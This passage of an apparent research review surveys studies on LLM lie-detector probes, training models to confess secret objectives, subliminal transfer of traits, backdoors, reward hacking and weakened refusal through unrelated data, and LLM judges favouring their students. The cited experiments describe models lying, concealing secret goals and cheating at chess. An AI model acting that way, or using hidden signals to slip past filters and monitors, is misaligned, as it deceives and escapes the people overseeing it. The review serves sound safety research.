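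The judge's instructions also counted omissions and technically true but misleading statements as lying, whereas the researchers define a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false. The choice of definition affects what a detector can find. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that probes trained on true and false statements catch lies better than they catch misleading statements that are not false.

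So many changed labels might seem enough to explain the low scores on new lie types. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of lies and honest answers, and a random share $e$ of the labels in each group is wrong. If a detector's true AUROC is $A$, its measured AUROC will be

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-2e)\,A+e$$

Random label errors could explain the gap only if they were concentrated in the unfamiliar types, because no detector could average 0.95 on the familiar types if more than 5% of those labels were wrong at random. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, the top of the range that Hopkins and colleagues found. But GPT-5 changed 25% of the labels, and nobody knows how many errors remained.

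Consistent errors are a better explanation because a detector can learn them. If GPT-5 labels every change of mind after a user's objection as a lie, a detector trained on those labels will learn to detect changes of mind. It will score well on similar examples but badly on chess.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest other reasons for the failure. The model that followed the star may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case it isn't hiding anything when it gives another reason. Some sycophantic answers may be reflexes rather than attempts to mislead. A role may change what the model believes while it plays that role. In each case the label would be wrong or impossible to learn from the model's self-knowledge, even if the model had written all the data itself.

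### Matching the detector to the text it reads

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) varied the source of the text more directly in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They studied a method that uses a lie detector to reduce expensive human checking. The detector, a linear probe, scores each response before anyone labels it. Suspicious responses go to a careful, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that plausible lies can fool. The model is then trained on the resulting preferences.

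Two rates determine whether this is practical. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful responses that it flags. Developers can catch more lies by lowering the threshold, but they then get more false alarms.

The researchers used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 examples that each contain a system prompt with a sensitive fact and two responses, one that reveals the fact and one that hides it. People or leading commercial models had written these responses in advance. The researchers also had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts. They then trained lie detectors on either the prewritten responses or the Llama models' own, and used them on fine-tuning data of the same kind or the other kind.

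| Detector's training data | Fine-tuning data | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Outside text | Fewest for both the 8B and 70B models |
| Outside text | Target's own text | Most for both; over half of truthful responses for 8B when the detector had to catch nearly all lies |
| Target's own text | Outside text | Much worse for 70B than for 8B, close to the worst combination |
| Target's own text | Target's own text | Few for 70B, similar to the best combination until the detector had to catch more than 90% of lies |

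Results were worst when a detector trained on outside text checked the target's own text, but best when outside text was used throughout, so outside text wasn't bad in itself. The researchers think the outside responses gave the detector a clearer signal because they were shorter and followed instructions better. They advise developers who fine-tune a model on its own responses to train the detector on those responses too.

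Comparisons between the two detectors are less certain because the researchers fitted them differently. They standardised each feature and chose the settings by cross-validation for the outside-text detector, but used a single scaling factor and a fixed setting for the other. The difference in fitting can't explain why the same detector did much worse on one kind of text than on the other.

The mismatch mainly increased the work of checking, and a high false alarm rate did not always make the final model more dishonest. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the models fine-tuned on outside text were more honest than those fine-tuned on the target's own text, with either detector. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the differences between the four combinations of detector and fine-tuning text were mostly within the noise.

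Changing the dataset used to train a lie detector can do as much harm as changing the model that wrote the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the DolusChat detector flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama responses. A detector trained on MASK, another honesty test, flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For Qwen models, detectors trained on MASK flagged 43% to 67% of truthful responses.

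### Own lies that are still acted

In this comparison the target wrote its own lies, but only 27% to 29% of the deceptive responses came without an explicit instruction to deceive. The rest came from prompts that included one, for example a statement that a "deceptive mode" was active. GPT-4o-mini then classified the responses as truthful or deceptive.

Some of the lies read like a performance. In one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reassures a producer about a failing advertising campaign, and its answer includes stage directions for a nervous smile at the start and nervous laughter later. A detector trained on such lies could come to rely heavily on cues that would be useless against a model that was really trying to deceive someone.

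Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that responses collected this way are not strictly on-policy, although they are closer to the models' usual style than DolusChat's short replies. A model's activations may also differ between requested and spontaneous lies, so a detector trained on the target model's own text could still miss the spontaneous ones.

### When borrowed lies are enough

The FIBS dataset provides the strongest evidence that off-policy lies can train a useful detector. About three quarters of its transcripts came from existing datasets. The researchers added to these transcripts a question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, and an honest or dishonest reply. The assistant could therefore lie and then admit or deny it, or tell the truth and then describe its answer correctly or falsely. Only two of the monitored models wrote any of the data, and they wrote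 3% and 0.7% of it.

To guard against shortcuts, Hollinsworth and colleagues included equal numbers of honest and dishonest transcripts and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where they collected on-policy lies from various models, they also added off-policy examples so that a probe couldn't use that difference to guess the label. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, taking the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5, as correct.

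The researchers tested the probes on agents that carried out a user's task while secretly pursuing another. After each action, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved with more training data.

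The probes also worked where the text alone couldn't reveal the lie. Two models trained to have different hidden goals both denied having one of those goals. The denial was true for only one of them, and a probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in a similar setting, but that failure did not mean the information was missing from the model's activations.

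These results are compatible with those of Hopkins and colleagues, because the studies differed in almost every other way too. FIBS has 28 families of data, and its labels depend on facts in the transcript instead of guesses about belief. Its probes also read activations from several layers. The agents in its main tests were following instructions to pursue the secret task, so the results don't show how well the probes would catch an agent that chose to pursue one without being told to.

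A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence about the source of its training data. The new lies may have been about another subject, the labels may have followed a different definition, or the model may not have known that its statement was false. As with steering vectors, showing that the source was at fault requires a comparison that changes only the author of the examples. A good score doesn't prove that the source was harmless either, since a shortcut learned from the training data will still work if the test data contains it too.

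### Teaching a model to confess

Developers can also use false answers to teach a model to admit what it has done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning for this purpose in *Spilling the Beans*. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made a short dialogue from each answer. The assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They then trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 dialogues, including the wrong answers.

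The habit of confessing carried over to much more serious situations. The researchers gave the trained model a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it not to reveal the objective. They questioned it and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct. The score rose from 0 to 0.98, but the model now gave false answers to 39% of new factual questions.

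In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li describe trying to avoid that side effect by replacing the invented errors with mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes. They asked the model each question from MMLU-Pro ten times and kept those it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. One version of the training data used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given, and the other used "foreign" answers that it had never chosen. "Foreign" here doesn't mean that another model wrote the text. The questions and the wording of the confessions were the same in both versions.

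Training on foreign answers worked much better than training on the model's own mistakes. In one test, the researchers gave each model a right or wrong answer as if it were the model's own, and told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on foreign answers confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than for GPT-4.1 without this training. The gap between the two models was even larger when they had a secret objective to admit.

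The model trained on foreign answers also lost much more accuracy. On new factual questions that the original model could answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The post gives the original model's error rate as "essentially 0%" in one place and 9% in another, so training on the model's own mistakes added somewhere between 2 and 11 percentage points of error. All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from a single training run for each version, so another model or run could give different results.

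A likely explanation is that the model's own mistakes aren't lies. When GPT-4.1 is trained to admit that an answer it thought may be right was false, it learns to accept a correction. When the answer is one it would never choose, it learns to say something it presumably knows is false and then admit it. Li and colleagues found support for this using hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to confess according to the true answers largely removed the wider effect on honesty, while training it to confess according to its own beliefs restored most of that effect.

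Chaurasia and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. They compared training with mistakes that GPT-4.1 made about 13% of the time and training with mistakes it made about 65% of the time. The two resulting versions were about equally good at revealing secret objectives, and both did much worse than the version trained with foreign answers. This counts against a simple effect of confidence, but not against a difference between answers the model sometimes believes and answers it never does. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of not believing an answer from the effect of never having produced it.

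They also checked whether the model trained on its own mistakes had merely learned to reject its own answers. It did reject its own wrong answers more often, at 47% against 27% for the other model, but both models rejected foreign wrong answers 89% of the time, so this explanation fails too.

The two groups use "on-policy" in opposite ways, which makes their results easy to misread. Li and colleagues call the invented errors on-policy because training teaches the model to produce them. Chaurasia and colleagues call the same kind of error off-policy because the model didn't make it before training. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the confessions and left the wrong answers as background text, the model revealed no details of its secret objectives. Both sets of results suggest that the model has to learn to give the false answer as well as to admit it.

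A developer can keep the benefit without giving users a model that gets facts wrong. Li and colleagues left GPT-4.1 unchanged while it worked, then had a separately trained copy answer questions about the finished transcripts. The copy was slightly worse at detecting secret objectives and revealed fewer of their details, but it was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. It still did far better than GPT-4.1 itself did when questioned.

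## Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the target picks up a trait from training examples that contain nothing a reader would connect with that trait, unlike the examples that taught GPT-4.1 to confess, which contained confessions. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published the final version of their study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

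In the best-known experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and this copy came to prefer owls too.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 flag any list with a possible link to cats, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives. Qwen named the cat as its favourite animal 2.0% of the time before training and 67.7% of the time, averaged over six runs, after training on about 10,000 lists.

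### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when the source and target start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the source's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The source's outputs then differ from the target's by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the target takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

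$$\delta=\eta\,J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the source's change is

$$\Delta^\top\delta=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the target moves towards the source or, at worst, at right angles to the source's change. This holds whatever $x$ is about, so even lists of numbers work, provided that the source's change affects the numbers at all.

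If the target starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the source's in many ways unrelated to the trait, and its own matrix $J$ turns those differences into a different movement. The guarantee then no longer holds, although transfer may still happen.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained a copy to match only three extra outputs of the source, which had no role in classifying digits. The copy correctly classified more than half of the test digits, compared with 10% by chance.

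The argument covers a single small training step and a source model whose weights were altered. The owl-loving source model got its preference from a system prompt, and its weights were unchanged, so another explanation is needed for how a prompt can act like a change to the model.

### The direction behind the numbers

Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt acts like a steering vector. They averaged the source's activations with the cat prompt and subtracted the average with a neutral prompt. They then measured how fine-tuning had shifted the target's activations on the same kind of input. The two directions became closely aligned during training, but when the target was trained on numbers from a neutral source, their cosine similarity stayed around 0.1.

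Experiments tested whether these directions caused the transfer. Numbers from the source passed on almost none of the preference when its direction was removed but its cat prompt was kept, and they did pass it on when the direction was added without the prompt. Removing the learned direction from the trained target eliminated more than half of the effect. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, whose vectors couldn't steer the original model at all, didn't transfer through numbers either.

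On this account, a steering vector for cats makes the model talk about cats, which a filter can catch, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers. Those changes depend on how the model arranges its concepts, so a vector for cats in another model would favour different numbers. A copy of the original model can predict the numbers better by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of cats.

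### Numbers from a different model

To check this prediction, Blank and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on numbers from OLMo 3 7B, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. The table shows how often each target named the source's animal.

| Source and target | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo to Qwen | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
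| Qwen to OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen to OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

Qwen's rate did not rise after training on OLMo's numbers, and the two rises in the other direction were tiny next to the 66-point gain within one model. Four other sizes of Qwen 2.5 also showed little or no gain after training on the 7B model's cat numbers, with rates changing by between −3.7 and +0.7 points.

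The falls in the table suggest that training on numbers changes how a model talks about animals, so a control trained on the other model's neutral numbers would be a fairer comparison than the untrained model. Questions that ask for a one-word answer can also miss a preference. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many of their trained models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the source model's animal in everyday answers. They also found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

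Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made the most systematic comparison, with proper controls. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that differed in random starting weights, pretraining data (order for Pythia, content for OLMo), or both. For each relationship between source and target, they counted the runs in which the target gave the source's animal a higher probability than any control did. The gains below are medians among those runs only.

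| Source and target share | Pythia runs | Pythia gain | OLMo runs | OLMo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, though the early failures suggested it did. But it was much stronger when the source and target came from the same finished pretrained model, and sharing only the random starting weights was a poor substitute. Some of the largest cross-model gains in Pythia came after long training that damaged the target's general use of language.

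### What can pass within one model

A preference for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt, so *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex traits can transfer in the same way. The researchers trained a Qwen 3.6 model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting, and to 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models. A copy trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

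A different model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, did not learn to count letters from the letter-counting model's answers. It scored 9.5% after training on them and 9.3% after training on the ordinary model's answers. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

In the most worrying result, Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen model to hack its environment in a test where it could beat a strong chess engine only by cheating. Copies of the model were trained on number sequences it had generated while steered, and then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for controls trained on other number sequences. Each copy played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of them.

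General misbehaviour can pass through numbers too. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues report that number sequences from a misaligned source led the target to give malicious responses 29.55% of the time. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training cut this to 6.45%. This requires knowing the direction, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that a developer who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know which one to look for.

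Testing only for the source's exact trait can also miss a related trait in the target. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers, such as colours or cities. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the one the source preferred. For example, a source that liked emerald could raise the target's preference for green more than for emerald.

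These wider results weaken the steering-vector account somewhat, because a single vector may be enough to pass on a favourite animal but not a skill. Dubiński and colleagues tested several skills, including predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. They optimised a single steering vector directly for this task, and it did as well as the subliminally trained copy on familiar inputs. On inputs between the familiar ones, the vector explained 11% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 29% for the copy.

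### How much weakened refusal carries over

For behaviour control, the important question is whether a source model with damaged safeguards can damage the target model's safeguards. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B by steering against it at several strengths. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on each weakened model's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a control copy on the unsteered model's answers to the same prompts.

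They then sent all the models 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio from the attack success rates (ASR):

$$\tau=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{target}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{control}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened source}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{unsteered source}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the target lost only as much resistance as the control, and a ratio of 1 means it lost as much as the source. The unsteered Llama gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests, and its control copy to 2%. For Qwen, the figures were 4% and 6%.

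| Steering strength | Llama source | Qwen source | Llama target | Qwen target | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama kept its safeguards until the source model had lost nearly all of its own, but Qwen lost some at every strength shown. In the worst case, Qwen went from 6% to 60%, although its training data contained no harmful requests or answers. Refusal datasets usually include harmless prompts with ordinary answers, and those answers could evidently weaken the target's safeguards if a compromised, related model wrote them.

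It is less certain that the signal was hidden. The researchers removed garbled and repetitive answers, but not differences in tone. A model steered away from refusing may also give fewer warnings and agree more eagerly, and a target model could learn these habits from the visible text. The researchers also didn't try steering the source in a random direction, which could have separated the effect of suppressing refusal from the effects of disturbing the source in general.

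### Sampled text and full probabilities

A developer can train a target on the text a source writes, or on the probabilities the source assigns to many possible next tokens. The text shows only the token chosen at each position, while the probabilities also show the alternatives. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training data for different properties of the source.

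One property was knowledge from two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. The other was a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the source refuse any request containing a trigger. The targets were two Qwen and two Gemma models, each the same size as its source or smaller. They learned from number lists or from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. The table gives averages over the four targets.

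| Property | Before | Text, numbers | Text, Dolly | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusal when triggered | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Knowledge of the test passed through text alone, but transferring the backdoor required the source model's output probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues explain this difference by how often each property affects the source's output. Training on the test changes that output in many places, while a backdoor has little effect on text without the trigger.

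The evidence that test knowledge passes through numbers is uneven. On GPQA, all four targets began close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the smallest Qwen, numbers from a source with no test training raised the score to 28.3%, nearly as much as the 29.8% from the test-trained source. The difference on ARC-Challenge is more convincing, with 47.4% from the source with no test training and 56.3% from the test-trained one. Most of the results come from a single training run.

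The failure of the backdoor may have more to do with the amount of data, since Mansurov and colleagues trained on only 3,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues used a backdoor that made the source answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. When they trained targets on the source's probabilities, 90,000 number sequences were enough for the targets to answer in French 23.5% of the time to prompts with such a name, and never to other prompts. When they trained on text alone, a target needed millions of sequences before it showed the behaviour, and its rate reached 17.0% at one point but ended at 8.5%. Such a rule is therefore much harder to pass on through sampled text, but it can still get through.

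Training on the source's full probabilities also weakens the protection that a different model provides. When Tang and colleagues trained targets this way, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the outside source had more effect than a source built from the target's own base model. The text didn't mention bears, but the training included the probabilities for animal names, so much of the signal was related to bears. In a related test, removing those names from the training objective eliminated almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

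### Relatives as the riskier source

For style and reasoning, evidence favours using data from the target itself or a close relative, because familiar text requires smaller changes to the target's weights. But for avoiding hidden traits, a source from another model family is safer, at least when the target learns from ordinary sampled text. The riskiest source is another model built from the same pretrained weights.

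Product names are a poor guide to which models are related. The "DeepSeek" model that wrote the *SafeChain* responses is a fine-tuned Llama, so its closest relatives are other models built from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The match is closest when a company uses last year's assistant to write refusals for a new assistant on the same base. But a related model is only dangerous if it has an unwanted trait to pass on, and nearly all of these experiments added one deliberately.

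Having the target write its own data doesn't remove the risk entirely. As in the owl experiment, a THINKSAFE target trains on its answers without the instruction that shaped them. The target is meant to learn to refuse, but it could also pick up anything else that the instruction changes. Over-refusal, the most obvious side effect, was reassuringly low after THINKSAFE, but this doesn't rule out others.

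Using data from a different model family does not protect against traits that show in the content. Phrasing and layout pass between families, and so does a refusal boundary if the examples include cases near it. A few of DeepSeek-R1's answers included such cases and taught Qwen to censor questions about Taiwan. Tang and colleagues note that deliberately built data can also pass a preference from one family to another after filtering, although Feng and colleagues report that readers can often find faint traces of the preference in one such dataset.

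Rewording the data doesn't reliably remove hidden traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which traits passed through faithful paraphrases. Blank and colleagues reproduced this with a Llama model that had a preference for tigers and reworded ordinary instructions for another copy of itself. The effect depends on which model does the rewording, so a developer who uses a model related to the target to reword an unrelated model's text may add a hidden trait that the original didn't have.

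A model may be able to pass on a trait without writing any of the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models on their own answers, which another model only scored. The scoring model's trait reached the trained model in 17 of 48 experimental settings.

How a model is trained can matter as much as where its data came from. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen on 25,800 number lists from a model that preferred cats. Qwen then named the cat 3% of the time when they had updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when they had trained the smallest possible LoRA adapter. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed the preference on strongly, so subliminal learning is not limited to low-rank training such as LoRA, as Blank and colleagues had believed. LoRA helps to preserve a model's reasoning during safety training, but it may also pass on more of a hidden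 trait if the data comes from a related model that has one.

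## Related judges, provenance records and tests for source effects

Developers can also get misleading test results if they use a model related to the source to judge the target. In the earlier example, the source model refuses 50 harmless questions about medication. If the target learned to refuse exactly those questions, a person checking its answers would count the 50 refusals as mistakes, but the source model would probably mark them as correct and give the target a perfect score. Inherited style can also inflate a score, because a judge may rate answers higher when they resemble its own.

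### How much judges favour their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the problem and measured the effect of inherited habits. It distinguishes three ways a judge can be related to the source model: the two can be the same model, one can have learned from the other's weights or text, or both can belong to one family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against one another on two collections of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

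Let $w_{AB}$ be the share of comparisons that judge $B$ awards to the student of source $A$. For two sources, $A$ and $B$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{AA}-m_A}{m_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-m_B}{m_B}\right),\qquad m_A=\frac{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}{2},\quad m_B=\frac{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}{2}$$

On AlpacaEval, for example, each judge favoured its own student. GPT-4o chose its own Mistral student in 55.1% of the comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, which is 45.95%. Gemini chose its own student in 63.2% of the comparisons, which is 16.9% above the average for that student. The score is the mean of the two excesses, 18.4%.

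Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For the Llama and Gemini pair, it was 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. For the GPT-4o and Llama pair, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7% respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later, had scores of 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini and roughly zero when paired with Llama.

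A score near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the formula only measures disagreement between judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same kind of answer, they will agree about the students and the score won't reflect their shared bias. A positive score doesn't prove unfairness either, since a judge with a sensible and consistent standard would write answers that meet it, and would then prefer students that had learned to do the same. To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Compared with the majority verdicts of these three people, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

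The exact size of the bias also depends on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, so the evidence that the bias exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

The researchers then varied how the source and judge were related and how the student learned. They used Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair throughout.

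| Link between the training data and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, answering the same prompts it had learned from | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the data (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote it (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |
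| The judge only chose between answers, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge wrote four examples, shown in the prompt without training | −2.7% |

A judge's bias was almost as strong when the new student had learned from the judge's text through another model, and this indirect link mattered more than a shared family name. Subliminal learning, by contrast, depends mainly on shared pretrained weights. A developer worried about hidden traits should therefore check which weights the source model came from, while one choosing a judge should check whose text the target has learned from, directly or indirectly.

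The two conditions behind the drop from 23.6% to 5.2% differed in both the training method and the source model's role. In supervised fine-tuning the source model wrote the answers, while in DPO it only picked the better of two. Li and colleagues interpret the drop as favouring DPO, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the source model writing the answers. It also provides little evidence about DPO pairs in which one model wrote every preferred answer.

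When Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human writing or with answers from many other models, the score rose steadily with the share of the original data that remained, and they found no safe threshold. The smallest student models they tested also tended to score higher than the largest, perhaps because small models pick up repeated surface habits more easily than anything else.

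The judges apparently favoured their own students' answers without recognising them. When asked to identify those answers, they did no better than guessing, although a small BERT classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time. Another model was also used to rewrite the answers before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic differences lowered the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. A good part of the bias therefore comes from presentation, but much of it remains when only style or only formatting is removed, just as a classifier could still detect signatures in translated text.

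These results are for general questions that can have several good answers. The score was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming. Li and colleagues didn't test refusals, so their results don't cover the case of the 50 medication questions, where the judge shares the source's mistaken boundary.

Judge bias towards models trained on the judge's own answers also cannot explain why mixed-source preference pairs failed. GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers in one of Wang and colleagues' datasets and also graded the attacks, yet the models trained on that data were among the least safe. If GPT-4o was biased in their favour, the true gap between them and the safer models was larger than reported.

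### Remedies, and judges that fail together

Li and colleagues tested five remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled, with GPT-4 as the judge and its students Vicuna and Alpaca among the models compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related side than the other side. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 when the judge was told to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 when the judge was asked for step-by-step reasoning. Applying a single correction to all judgements raised it to 20.7. Only a correction that varied with the context, estimated from similar labelled examples, reduced it substantially, to 7.3. The paraphrasing result is hard to reconcile with the gains from removing style, though the two tests used different judges and measures.

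The judge itself can also be trained on human data. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning two Llama models reduced their preference for their own summaries, most of all when the training data came from people. Data from several models reduced it only slightly more than data from one.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use a judge from a different family than the system being evaluated. Li and colleagues still found large biases in their main experiment, where the students were Mistral and Qwen models and none of the judges belonged to either family. The relationship that mattered was between the judges and the source model, which wrote the students' training data. The judge therefore also has to be unrelated to the source model and to any model whose outputs were used to train it.

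Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families for shared errors. One measure checks whether two models fail the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty and the models' separate failure rates would predict, with more weight on easy questions. Another checks whether they choose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity would predict. Both measures linked models within families, as expected, but also linked recent models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

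Kuai and colleagues then used three models as judges. A judge's approval was less reliable for models that tended to fail when it did. The correlation was about 0.5 on new multiple-choice questions and about 0.45 on mathematics problems. Part of this could reflect differences in the models' accuracy rather than favouritism, because the study measured reliability as the share of approved answers that were correct, and that share is lower for weaker models even if the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Its approvals will be correct 98% of the time for a model that is right on 90% of questions, but only 87% of the time for one that is right on 60%.

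Their remedy gave less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the model under test. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by their accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so correcting for shared errors added only 0.1 percentage points.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to assess a judge either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one of them, Skywork, lacked the others' bias about length. Judges can differ in this way even if they agree with human verdicts equally often, which matters to a developer who knows that the training data changed the length of the target's answers.

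### What developers write down

Choosing an unrelated judge requires knowing which models contributed to the data, but the published records are scattered. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) first tried to trace these contributions by hand. After many hours they still had no reasonably complete picture of even one model. They then built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that searches official papers, model cards, dataset pages and code, and traces each model or dataset it finds to its own sources.

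For four unusually well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 relationships that a second check confirmed from the cited evidence. A wider count came to 1,654, of which 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 involved inherited weights. A record of which model a developer fine-tuned would therefore miss most of the influence of other models.

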